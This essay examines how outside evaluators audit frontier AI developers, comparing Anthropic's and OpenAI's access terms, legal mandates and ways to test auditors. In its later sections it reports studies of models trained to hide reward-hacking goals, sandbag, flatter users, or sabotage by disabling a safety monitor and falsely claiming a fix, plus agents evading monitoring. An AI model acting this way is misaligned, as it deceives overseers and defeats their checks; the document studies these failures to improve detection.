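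An evaluator who depends on being invited back may also avoid the subjects a company finds most sensitive. Avoiding them would make the evaluator less candid and, over several years, less competent in those subjects.

### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed that they should have "editorial independence". But as late as October 5, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to Reuters' sources in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (The Indian Express). Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. Anthropic's position appeared to have softened by October 8.

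On October 14, METR publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. The next day, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". OpenAI followed on November 16 with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models.

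The terms at Anthropic come from its own statements, as reported in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. The terms at OpenAI come mainly from announcements by the company and Apollo, which the blog thezvi quotes at length.

| | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI with four organizations |
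|---|---|---|
| Team | Six METR employees | Six people from Apollo |
| Time | Access had begun by October 15 | Four months for Apollo; six weeks for Transluce, with about eight more planned in early 2027 |
| Subject | Levels of risk, incidents and company practices | A separate, narrower question for each organization |
| Access | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have | Selected models, data, monitoring records and other material, depending on the assessment |
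| Main exclusions | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Material outside the agreed scope; no access to internal Slack messages |
| Interviews | Staff are encouraged to share information as they would with a colleague | Apollo may speak freely only to employees OpenAI has approved, but can ask for others |
| Redactions | Only in narrow categories fixed in advance; METR can dispute them publicly | OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence; Apollo can explain the effect on its conclusions |
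| Publication | Anthropic has no veto over METR's findings | Apollo will publish two reports; Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models; Goodfire reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

METR's wider scope lets it follow a problem from one part of Anthropic to another. If its staff hear that a team skipped a test, they can look for the records and ask who approved the decision. At OpenAI, an Apollo assessor who hears this from an employee not on the approved list must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with that employee.

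Apollo also can't publish information from a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. This is better than silence, and requiring confirmation protects OpenAI when an employee says something mistaken in casual conversation. But an employee's remark is most useful when no record exists, and if OpenAI refused to confirm such a remark, Apollo could tell readers only that something was missing.

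One advantage of the narrower arrangement is that Apollo has definite claims to check. OpenAI says that its training did not reward models for covertly working against their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behavior, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that any reasoning behind it would be detectable. Readers will be able to compare Apollo's verdict with each claim. METR has more freedom at Anthropic, but six people with access to a large company's internal systems could easily spend months reading without reaching a conclusion.

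Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs makes this objection in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic compares its arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. Krell replies that large banks get whole teams, rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He expects METR's six to find real problems in the areas they have time to reach but leave others unreviewed. The same must be true of Apollo's six, though the shortage is less severe because their subject is smaller.

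Both companies also limit how evaluators can use what they learn. The METR team at Anthropic works separately even from METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects, who can't see its material. The companies have discussed barring an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time, Reuters' sources said. Such rules protect trade secrets but make it harder for evaluators to compare developers. Anthropic's exclusion of model architecture could also weaken audits of its monitoring, because a model's design can affect how much of its reasoning people can read. The company says it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it.

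METR's terms are also the best Anthropic offers. The company has three tiers of access, and SecureBio is in the lowest, where evaluators do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. SecureBio's specialists are probably better qualified than METR's to judge a claim that a model falls below a biological threshold, but they have fewer rights to examine and report on it. Anthropic may give them more rights after the review.

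### The dispute over OpenAI's pledge

In September, after Anthropic pledged to embed evaluators, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to his company. Critics think the November terms fall well short of that. Von Arx pointed out that an employee who had no Slack and could discuss company information only with approved coworkers would hardly be an employee in the usual sense. Mother Jones added that OpenAI can in many cases approve the individual members of the assessment teams and gives each organization different terms.

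According to the blog thezvi, the four assignments also omit the basic audit task of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Still, thezvi welcomed the choice of organizations and thought their work worth doing. Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had dismissed, said he had seen outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access that he thought Altman had already promised.

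OpenAI says it is giving assessors deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, and that they can ask to speak to people outside the approved list. It also says that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. According to ITPro, OpenAI presented the program as supporting its commitments under a White House accord on AI safety.

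OpenAI may well meet the accord, but the terms don't fit the ordinary meaning of Altman's promise. The lack of standards doesn't explain the gap well, since Anthropic published broader terms a month earlier under the same conditions. The more plausible defense is that OpenAI is starting cautiously and will extend access once it trusts the assessors. The organizations can check this when Transluce's second assessment begins, because OpenAI has said it intends to give Transluce more models, deeper access to its tests, and information on how the results affect releases. If OpenAI gives less, the organizations can only complain or leave.

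### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Balesni and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. All three had been closely involved in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for it.

OpenAI suspected researchers on its staff of telling an outside safety researcher about the internal designs of its models, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times. Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and saw that some had used disappearing messages to talk to that person. OpenAI fired the suspected employees a week later.

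OpenAI's research leaders said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. They said there had been a significant breach of trust beyond what the three fired safety researchers had described in public, in a statement reproduced on October 9 in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. They denied that the firings had anything to do with raising safety concerns, and said OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for that.

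The researchers dispute this. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, without specifying what he had said or when. He added that "talking to METR was my job," according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organizations, which he took as an accusation of leaking intellectual property. He denied the accusation. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that the three said in an open letter that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Korbak believed he was really fired for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

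Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. Disappearing messages are consistent with either a leak or ordinary privacy. OpenAI has a fair point about trust, because a company that can't rely on its staff to follow disclosure rules will probably show auditors less.

Auditors may learn less from employees even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct. Employees who don't know exactly which conversations led to their colleagues losing their jobs have good reason to stay on subjects the company has clearly approved. Wang feared that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups could be next. METR's best interviewer could therefore learn less at OpenAI than a mediocre one might have learned in August.

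A law could reduce the problem by stating what employees may tell an authorized auditor, how the auditor must protect that information, and what happens to a company that retaliates. Clear rules would also help the company, which could then discipline an employee for sending trade secrets to anyone else without seeming to punish cooperation with an audit.

### The White House Accord and the legal mandates

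The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026, creates no such rules. According to the National Law Review, the accord sets out four layers of checking. A company monitors its models' abilities and behavior, an internal team checks the monitoring, an independent external auditor or evaluator checks whether it all works, and an independent committee of the board oversees the results.

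This is a sensible order of work, but the accord is voluntary and carries no penalties. It sets no auditor qualifications, methods or access rules, and does not require anyone to publish a report. A signatory could hire a firm with no experience of advanced models and still appear to comply. The signatories do say it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which requires annual audits from 2028, gives auditors rights of access, and prescribes what the audits must contain. The fixed schedule may improve auditors' competence as much as the access does, because an audit organization that knows it will have work every year can afford to train people for it. But annual audits may be too infrequent for developers that change their models and safety frameworks every few months.

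Article 92 of the EU's AI Act gives a public body, the European Commission, the power to evaluate general-purpose models. The Commission can use it to check whether a provider complies with the law when the provider's documents aren't enough to tell, or to investigate serious risks across the EU. It can request access to the model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means. It can also appoint experts to do the evaluation. They must have scientific or technical expertise in AI and be independent of any provider. A provider that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

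Experts appointed by the Commission under Article 92 of the EU AI Act wouldn't need a developer's invitation, so they could ask awkward questions without worrying about being invited back. But Article 92 permits evaluations without requiring regular ones, so it doesn't guarantee the steady practice that builds a skilled team.

The EU's Digital Services Act does guarantee auditors regular work. Since 2023 it has required the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit at least once a year, to open their data and premises to the auditors, and to publish the reports with confidential material removed. Auditors must have technical competence and experience in managing risk. However, each platform chooses its own auditor, and large accounting firms did much of the first round of audits, whose reports became public in late 2024.

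Those first reports relied heavily on interviews, written policies and checks of internal controls, the methods accounting firms know best. These methods work well for checking whether a platform has, for example, a procedure for assessing risks to children, but less well for finding out what its recommendation system shows a 14-year-old. To learn that, an auditor would have to set up test accounts or examine the system's data and code. The law gave auditors the access to do this, but didn't ensure that a platform would choose a firm that was good at it.

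### When governments should audit developers themselves

If a legal right to inspect doesn't make auditors competent, a government has to decide which audits to leave to private firms and which to do itself. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine audit regimes, including those for aircraft safety, nuclear cybersecurity, company accounts, medical software and large online platforms. They found that public bodies tend to be more involved where an industry's risks are severe and uncertain, claims are expensive to verify, auditors need sensitive information, and a few companies dominate the market.

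From this they derive a decision in three steps:

1. Judge how critical the audit is, meaning how serious and uncertain the risks are, how costly it is to verify the developer's claims, and how sensitive the information is.
2. Ask who has the staff, skills and access to do the audit efficiently, or could build them, given how many audits are needed.
3. Choose the type of auditor that fits both answers.

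Private auditors can do most of the work of auditing company accounts under public oversight, because many firms need audits, the methods are well understood, and the information is less dangerous. By contrast, the methods for testing whether a model can be made to help with a biological attack are not standardized, and a detailed report could itself help an attacker. Stein and colleagues recommend that a public body take a direct part in such tests when they require more access than an ordinary user has, perhaps with experts it appoints. They would leave simple benchmark tests and audits of a company's governance and security largely to private auditors under public oversight.

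A public body, or auditors it appointed, would therefore take over much of the work that METR and Apollo now do inside AI companies. Those auditors could still include METR and Apollo, but the government would choose them and set their terms. California's November proposal would also have the state assign auditors.

A public body would need a large staff to do this. Stein and colleagues estimate that a country like the US would need hundreds of audit staff, with up to a dozen people gathering evidence on a single threat. The White House Accord, signed by six companies, names four areas of concern: cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats, and models that hack systems in unintended ways. If all the audits ran at once, a dozen people for each area at each company would come to 288. Moving staff between companies could reduce that number, but someone would also have to develop the tests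 and review private auditors.

A large auditing body would also need the right expertise and access. At the US Food and Drug Administration, which assesses medical devices directly, more than 70% of the people on audit teams are technical specialists. A body that mostly oversees private auditors can employ more generalists. Stein and colleagues want AI audit teams to include engineers, compliance specialists, and experts in subjects such as cybersecurity. They also want public bodies to have access to facilities, security systems, and models, and want the people who examine the most capable models closely to have security clearances.

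The public body should have access to private auditors' information as well as developers', because private auditors learn a lot but may have little reason to share it. In aviation and several of the other industries, public bodies learned enough from continued access to write clearer guidelines, and private auditors could then take over more of the work. California is trying something close to the reverse by recognizing private auditors before the state has much testing experience.

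The study compares how different industries divide up auditing, and does not show that public audits find more flaws. It assumes that a regime works better when its auditors suit its risks, which Stein and colleagues acknowledge is not a direct measure of effectiveness. Its nine cases can't rule out other explanations, such as politics or history. The staffing estimate is also rough and assumes a US industry worth $25 billion, its size in 2024. It is still a useful warning that a government can't acquire competence just by passing a law, since a dozen officials with unlimited powers could demand far more evidence than they could understand.

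### Does a competent audit need a mandate?

The case for legal powers sometimes goes further and claims that an audit without a mandate can't be competent at all. Its argument is roughly this:

1. To find a material flaw, an auditor has to see evidence the developer would prefer to keep private.
2. Without a legal duty, the developer won't show that evidence.
3. An audit that can't find material flaws isn't competent.
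4. Therefore no audit without a mandate is competent.

The first premise is often true but not always. METR found a serious gap in Anthropic's argument about automated research by working out why a staff survey was weak evidence. New York's state auditors found potential violations of the city's hiring law in bias audits that companies had already published. But no amount of skill will reveal a concealed problem, such as a dangerous internal test, if it appears in none of the records an auditor receives.

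The best reason to reject the second premise is that developers have also shown outsiders evidence that embarrassed them. While preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic invited METR to review internal data and interview staff over about 11 weeks. METR concluded that Anthropic's public August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration" in its AI development, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

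That finding about a safety document required no legal powers, and it could change a reader's view of how soon automated research might become dangerous. OpenAI likewise let METR and Redwood Research examine its monitoring system, and they found a way for agents to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. Companies have good reasons to invite such work. They want to fix faults before an attacker or a rogue model finds them, and customers and investors value an outside opinion more if the outsider has been able to criticize the company.

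A defender of the premise can answer that Anthropic also redacted its report in ways that kept METR from giving more detailed estimates. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, admitted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing exactly what was driving the acceleration could help others speed up too. More importantly, the public sees only the audits that companies agree to. A developer with a serious problem can refuse an audit, postpone it, or steer it towards another topic, and outsiders may never find out. The successful audits therefore show that voluntary auditing can find real faults, but not how often developers avoid audits that would find worse ones.

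The third premise confuses competence with access. An excellent auditor is still excellent when a company refuses access, at least for a while. Over several years, however, lack of access limits competence, because evaluators who never see internal systems can't become good at judging them. The argument therefore fails for any single audit but has some force for the profession as a whole, which needs regular, varied work that companies currently provide only when it suits them.

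Another objection is that legal duties make audits worse by encouraging companies to do the minimum. A developer that invites an evaluator has at least some interest in what the evaluator finds. If the law requires the audit, the developer's lawyers may ask only what they must do to comply, hire the cheapest auditor who meets the requirement, and tell staff to answer only what they are asked. Auditors who can earn a steady living from that work may stop developing better tests. The first audits under the Digital Services Act and New York's experience with Local Law 144 give this objection some support.

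Without a law, a reluctant company may do nothing, so even minimal compliance with a weak law may be an improvement. A more open developer could still invite METR to do extra work under such a law. It might instead replace its voluntary audits with the cheaper compulsory one, but a legislature can reduce that risk by specifying the questions an audit must answer while leaving the auditor free to choose the tests. A regulator could also repeat a sample of the audits and have the power to reject an auditor who had only read the policies.

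All of this requires a regulator that can recognize a shallow audit, and governments would have to recruit people with that skill from a small field. If the European Commission appointed experts tomorrow to test a model for signs of deception, it would probably choose from many of the same people who now negotiate with Anthropic and OpenAI for access. The appointment would give these experts stronger rights, but it wouldn't increase their number, and they wouldn't be auditing other developers while they worked for the Commission.

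## Testing whether auditors find the flaws

If the European Commission or a California agency has to choose among a small number of experts, it will want to know which of them find the flaws in a developer's documents. It can't tell from their published reports, because a report lists only the flaws an auditor found, and nobody knows how many the auditor missed. Five findings could be nearly all of the flaws or a small fraction of them.

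### Four ways to measure an auditor

A tester can plant flaws and see whether the auditor finds them. Because the tester knows the right answers, they can measure the detection rate directly. By including some sound cases, they can also measure how often the auditor raises a false alarm. But planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than the ones developers make by accident or hide on purpose.

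Giving several auditors the same case makes it possible to estimate how many flaws they miss without planting any. Suppose auditor A finds 12 flaws in a risk report, auditor B finds 10 while working separately, and 6 flaws are on both lists. A found 6 of B's 10, which suggests that A finds about 60% of flaws. If A's 12 flaws are 60% of the total, the report contains about 20. The two lists together have 16, so about four flaws are probably on neither list. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches.

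The calculation assumes that the auditors make independent mistakes and that every flaw is equally easy to find. If both overlook the same subtle problems, their lists will overlap more and the auditors will look better than they are. Someone also has to decide which findings are real, since a false alarm on one list will rarely appear on the other.

An inspector can read an auditor's working papers, the file of evidence and reasoning behind a conclusion. Even without knowing what the model can do, the inspector can discover that an auditor vouched for a developer's elicitation without opening a single transcript. But careful work doesn't guarantee that an auditor will find a flaw, and a careless auditor can still reach the right conclusion by luck.

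Another test compares an auditor's conclusions with later events. When a company corrects its published accounts, investors have reason to ask what its auditor missed. Similarly, after Anthropic disclosed the eleven-month gap in its classifiers, someone could have checked which outsiders had reviewed those safeguards during that period and whether the gap was within their scope. This method uses real flaws, but it is slow, and any flaw that is never discovered counts in the auditor's favor. The worst failures are also too rare to distinguish careful auditors from careless ones.

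### What a clean report is worth

An auditor's detection rate determines how much a reader learns when the auditor finds nothing. As an invented example, suppose that 300 of 1,000 safety claims contain a material flaw and that auditors wrongly flag 5% of the 700 sound claims. The table compares an auditor who finds 80% of flaws with one who finds 20%.

| | Finds 80% of flaws | Finds 20% of flaws |
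|---|---|---|
| Flawed claims the auditor flags | 240 | 60 |
| Flawed claims the auditor clears | 60 | 240 |
| Sound claims the auditor flags | 35 | 35 |
| Sound claims the auditor clears | 665 | 665 |
| All clean reports | 725 | 905 |
| Chance that a cleared claim is flawed | 60 ÷ 725 = 8% | 240 ÷ 905 = 27% |
| Chance that a flagged claim is flawed | 240 ÷ 275 = 87% | 60 ÷ 95 = 63% |

As a formula, where *p* is the share of claims with a flaw, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate:

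chance of a flaw after a clean report = *p*(1 − *d*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

Before the audit, a reader should put the chance of a flaw at 30%. A clean report from the better auditor should lower that estimate to 8%, while one from the weaker auditor should leave it near 30%, even though the two reports could have identical wording. The weaker auditor also clears 180 more claims, which makes it attractive to a developer that only wants a clean report.

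The chance that a claim is flawed despite a clean report depends on the share of all claims that are flawed, which nobody knows. If that share were only 5%, the chance would be about 1% with the better auditor and 4% with the weaker one. Whatever the share is, a reader can't calculate the chance without knowing the auditor's detection rate.

### Planted flaws in AI models

AI researchers have mostly planted flaws in models. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic proposed an "auditing game", in which one team builds a model with a known problem and auditors try to identify it. They trained a model to pursue reward hacking, or exploiting faults in the system that scores it, and then to conceal this goal. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams that investigated the model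 found the goal.

This result is encouraging because most of the teams found what the model was hiding. But four teams are too few to establish a success rate. If each team had only a 50% chance of success, at least three of the four would still succeed about 31% of the time.

Repeating the game with people is difficult. A team that knows the answer can't play again, and Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes recruiting enough experts for meaningful statistics as nearly impossible. AI agents can start afresh as many times as researchers like. In July 2025, Anthropic reported that a single agent playing the same game found the hidden goal 13% of the time. The rate was low partly because the agent tended to fixate on its early ideas. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Anthropic had used this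 game while developing the agent, so the agent might do worse on an unfamiliar one.

Another of Anthropic's agents found seven of ten planted behaviors, but it also produced many suspicious-looking transcripts that a person had to review. A commenter on the post complained that the agents had missed some of the more dangerous behaviors, including deliberately poor work on research. A detection rate that counts every flaw equally would not show whether an auditor had missed the more dangerous ones.

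Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test. They made 56 versions of one open-weight model, covering 14 behaviors, with two ways of teaching each behavior and two ways of training the model not to confess to it. Some flatter every user. Others subtly favor Russia's interests in policy discussions, or write code that passes a set of tests without solving the problem. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. A second AI model judged whether any of the guesses was right.

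With an ordinary chat interface, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts. The best additional tool, which used a helper model to write many varied texts for the target to continue, raised the rate to 58%. On the hardest group of models, the average success rate across all the tools was only 22.2%. These figures overstate how useful the agent would be in an audit, because the scoring did not penalize wrong guesses, and a report with one correct finding and nine false ones would be hard to use.

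Some tools made the agent perform worse. One of them altered a model's internal activity to make it more honest, and the agent's success rate fell to 22.3%. The altered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted effort investigating them. In other cases the agent had the evidence but misread it. One model grew peppier as a conversation went on, and the agent mistook this for sycophancy even though summaries available to it described the change.

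Human auditors appear to be better than agents at finding flaws, though the evidence is thin. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, gave a human auditor five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage Anthropic's work. When asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, one saboteur disabled the monitor's detection of misbehavior and reported that it had fixed the problem. An automated agent tested the models, producing about 2,100 transcripts, and the auditor had two hours to sort the saboteurs from the harmless models.

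The auditor classified all five models correctly. He put the chance that each saboteur was trying to sabotage Anthropic at more than 97%, and gave each harmless model less than 50%. The agent's own report and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had usually flagged the incriminating transcripts individually, but it lost this evidence when it summarized thousands of them. The auditor recovered it by reading some of the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

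Coin tosses would classify all five models correctly only once in 32 tries, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But an auditor who caught only half of such saboteurs would still catch all three one time in eight. The models also did not try to hide, and the auditor, Sam Bowman, does much the same job in Anthropic's real audits. The result is therefore better evidence about Anthropic's internal auditing than about what an outsider would find.

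Sandbagging, when a model deliberately does badly on tests, is a harder case. It matters for safety documentation because a developer may rely on low scores to argue that a model isn't dangerous. Sheshadri and colleagues report that in an earlier auditing game, seeing only the models' inputs and outputs was not enough to identify the sandbaggers. According to the paper on that game, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), ten models and one team of auditors were too few to produce a detection rate. Several techniques looked promising afterwards, when the researchers already knew which models were sandbagging. The paper describes this as weak evidence that the techniques would have worked in a blind test. A client should be equally wary of an auditor who demonstrates a method on a case with a known answer.

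### How closely a planted flaw resembles a real one

A planted behavior may be too easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that training a model on one narrow behavior changes a small, readable part of its internal workings, whereas a problem that emerged throughout training might be spread more widely. Participants in an auditing game also know, or strongly suspect, there is something to find. In a real audit, without that knowledge, they might stop after a week with no finding.

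Planted flaws can also make auditors look worse than they are. The models in AuditBench kept their original quirks after the researchers altered them, so an agent could report a genuine problem and get no credit because it wasn't the planted one. Success also varied a great deal among the 56 models, and it is unclear which of them most resemble what an auditor will face in a future frontier model. A client should therefore not expect an agent that scored 58% on AuditBench to find 58% of the problems in the next Claude or GPT model. The scores are better for comparing auditors or tools on the same models.

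A bigger limitation is that all these tests concern models rather than safety documentation. An auditor who is excellent at finding a model's hidden goal may not notice that a biological threshold is too high, or that a developer left three incidents out of its risk report. No auditing game has required the kind of reasoning that METR applied to Anthropic's staff survey. A test for document auditors would need documents with flaws in their evidence and reasoning.

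### How laboratories prove their skill

Medical and environmental laboratories have a routine method for this, called proficiency testing. An organization prepares identical samples, such as tubes of water with a little lead in them, and sends them to many laboratories. Each laboratory measures its sample and reports the result. The organization then compares that result with the assigned value, its best estimate of the right answer.

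The usual score is:

*z* = (laboratory's result − assigned value) ÷ standard deviation set for the test

Suppose the assigned value is 10 micrograms of lead per liter and the organizer sets the standard deviation at 0.5. By convention, a *z* score beyond 2 in either direction is a warning, and one of 3 or beyond is a failure. A laboratory that reports 10.6 has a *z* of 1.2, which is satisfactory. One that reports 11.6 has a *z* of 3.2 and would have to find out what went wrong.

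The organizers must themselves meet a standard, ISO/IEC 17043. Among other things, it requires them to show that they are competent to run the test, check that the samples are stable and sufficiently alike, and guard against laboratories copying one another's answers. Without the stability check, a laboratory could fail because its sample had deteriorated in the mail.

Proficiency tests have two weaknesses that would also affect tests of AI auditors. A laboratory that recognizes a test sample may give it to its best technician, so the score reflects its best work rather than its routine work. Some organizers also use the participants' results to set the assigned value, which is the result treated as correct. This works well if most participants are right, but if most AI auditors made the same mistake, the few who avoided it would get the worst scores.

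### Inspecting financial auditors

The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) relies on working papers instead. It inspects firms that audit more than 100 public companies every year, and smaller ones at least every three years. The most serious of its usual findings, a Part I.A deficiency, means that inspectors believe the firm signed its opinion without enough suitable evidence. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the share of inspected audits with such a deficiency at the six largest firms:

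| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Audits inspected in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% | 64 |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% | 64 |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% | 64 |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% | 64 |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% | 27 |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% | 29 |

Results elsewhere are mixed. Across all the firms the PCAOB inspected, the deficiency rate fell from 46% in 2023 to 39% in 2024, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025). *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (Bramwell, 2026) describes a PCAOB staff report that found continued improvement at a broad range of firms in 2025. But Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) put the 2025 rate for audits of brokerage firms at 66%. Canada's regulator found significant problems in 23% of the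 120 files it inspected in 2025, almost the same as in 2024, which followed a larger drop from 34% in 2023 (CPAB, 2026). Internationally, findings rose slightly in the 2025 survey covered by Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*.

These numbers don't measure the share of accounting errors that auditors miss. The PCAOB (2026) explains in its report on Deloitte that a deficiency doesn't necessarily mean the company's accounts are wrong. The auditor may have skipped a check that would have found nothing. An auditor can also do every required check and still miss a clever fraud.

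Inspectors also choose audits largely by risk and only some at random, so the 5% figure for Deloitte's inspected audits can't be generalized to all its audits. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* cautions against using the results to rank firms or compare years. The Center represents the audit profession and would rather its members not be ranked, but it is right about the sampling.

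The sharp fall in 2025 shows another problem, that the inspectors may change. *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), a commentary on Columbia Law School's Blue Sky Blog, estimates a 1 in 14,000 chance that the Big Four's drop from 20% to 8% was random. Continuing the earlier trend would have given 14% or 17%. Meanwhile, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members, cut its budget and required it to reduce its staff. Firms can contest draft findings in private, so the public can't see whether the board removed any.

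The commentary describes this as speculation. EY attributes its result to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff, and low rates have occurred before, since the Big Four's combined rate was only 12% in 2020. The 1-in-14,000 calculation also doesn't rule out a change in which audits the inspectors chose. Giving the same inspectors a sample of the 2024 and 2025 files, without telling them the year, could help settle the matter. Future inspectors of AI auditors should keep old files for this purpose, because otherwise nobody will know whether a better score means better auditors or more lenient inspectors.

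### An auditor of AI auditors

Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create a similar body for frontier AI, a nonprofit "auditor of auditors". The body could hold auditors to account, for example by revoking their accreditation, and would have to change its methods as quickly as the private sector does. The government would have the final say over its standards. They also want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund independent analysis of how good audits and auditors are, with the results made public.

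Such a body could use working papers to check whether an auditor had asked for the raw results behind a claim, tested whether the transcripts it received were complete, and recorded evidence against its conclusion. METR and Redwood left the kind of record inspectors would want when they traced 100 random messages during the Hugging Face investigation. A developer's confidentiality terms could prevent these inspections, so inspectors would need a right to see whatever the auditor saw.

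One objection is that inspectors would need the same scarce expertise as auditors. Someone who can't recognize weak elicitation in a developer's report won't recognize it in an auditor's file. If the new body hired ten good evaluators, ten fewer would be available to do audits. If it hired generalists, they would probably check whether files were complete and tidy, and auditors would learn to meet that standard.

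The objection is strong, but it depends on how much specialist time inspection takes. Suppose that 24 specialists do all the audits, inspectors examine one audit in four, and each inspection takes a tenth as long as the original audit. Inspection would take 24 × 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.6 of one specialist's time. These numbers are invented, and a real inspection might take longer, but inspection would still need far fewer people than the audits. Generalists could also do some of the work, such as checking dates and samples.

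Finding impartial inspectors may be harder than finding enough of them. The field has a few dozen organizations, so an inspector from Apollo Research would often be judging a competitor, a former colleague or a likely future employer. Borrowing inspectors from abroad or from universities would help a little. A test with planted errors relies less on the inspector's impartiality, because the organizer records the right answers before any auditor takes it.

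### A proficiency test for safety documentation

Such a test could borrow from the laboratories and the auditing games. The design below is a proposal, and its numbers are illustrative.

The organizer would write a realistic risk report for a fictional developer, with a set of records behind it, including raw scores, transcripts, staff survey answers, emails and several versions of the safety framework. The report would make 50 numbered claims, and experts would plant a material flaw in 15 of them. They might include:

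- a biology test that the developer ran with its safety filters on but describes as a measure of the model's full ability
- a small trial in which the developer treats an inconclusive result as proof that the model doesn't help beginners
- a summary of dangerous incidents that omits two from the internal log
- test results that come from an earlier version of the model than the one the developer released

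Some records should be available only on request, so that an auditor who never asks for the incident log can't find the omission, just as in a real audit. The organizer should also include sound claims that look suspicious, such as a surprisingly low score with a good explanation in the records. These would catch auditors who object to everything.

Each team taking the test would have the same number of days and could use AI agents as it does in real work. It would report and explain the flaws it found, and estimate the probability that each of the 50 claims contained a material flaw.

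The organizer would publish three scores for each team, broken down by subject. The detection rate is the share of planted flaws that the team found and explained correctly. A team that flags the biology claim because "the sample seems small", when the real problem is the filters, should get no credit. The false alarm rate is the share of sound claims that the team wrongly flagged. A reader could use these two rates in the clean-report formula, but the result would only be a rough guide, because real flaws may be harder to find than planted ones.

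The third score would measure whether a team's stated confidence deserves trust. For each claim, the organizer would square the difference between the team's stated probability of a flaw and the truth (1 for a flaw, 0 for none). A stated probability of 90% would score 0.01 if the claim was flawed and 0.81 if it was sound, so lower scores are better. With 15 flaws in 50 claims, a team that knew only this proportion and answered 30% every time would average 0.21. A team with a higher average would have scored better by giving that same answer for every claim without reading the report.

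A test on one report would give only a rough estimate of a team's skill. With ten planted flaws, a team that finds 60% of flaws on average would find at least eight about one time in six, and could be mistaken for a team that finds 80%. With 15 flaws the risk is smaller but still considerable, so the organizer should combine results from several reports before publishing a ranking or letting an agency use the scores to license anyone.

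The organizer will also make mistakes. A team may find a real flaw that nobody planted, as agents sometimes did in AuditBench. A panel that doesn't know which team reported the flaw should decide whether it is real, and the organizer should then correct the answer key for every team. Disputes about how to interpret a threshold would be common, so the organizer would be wise to plant mainly flaws that several experts agree are material once they are shown the answer.

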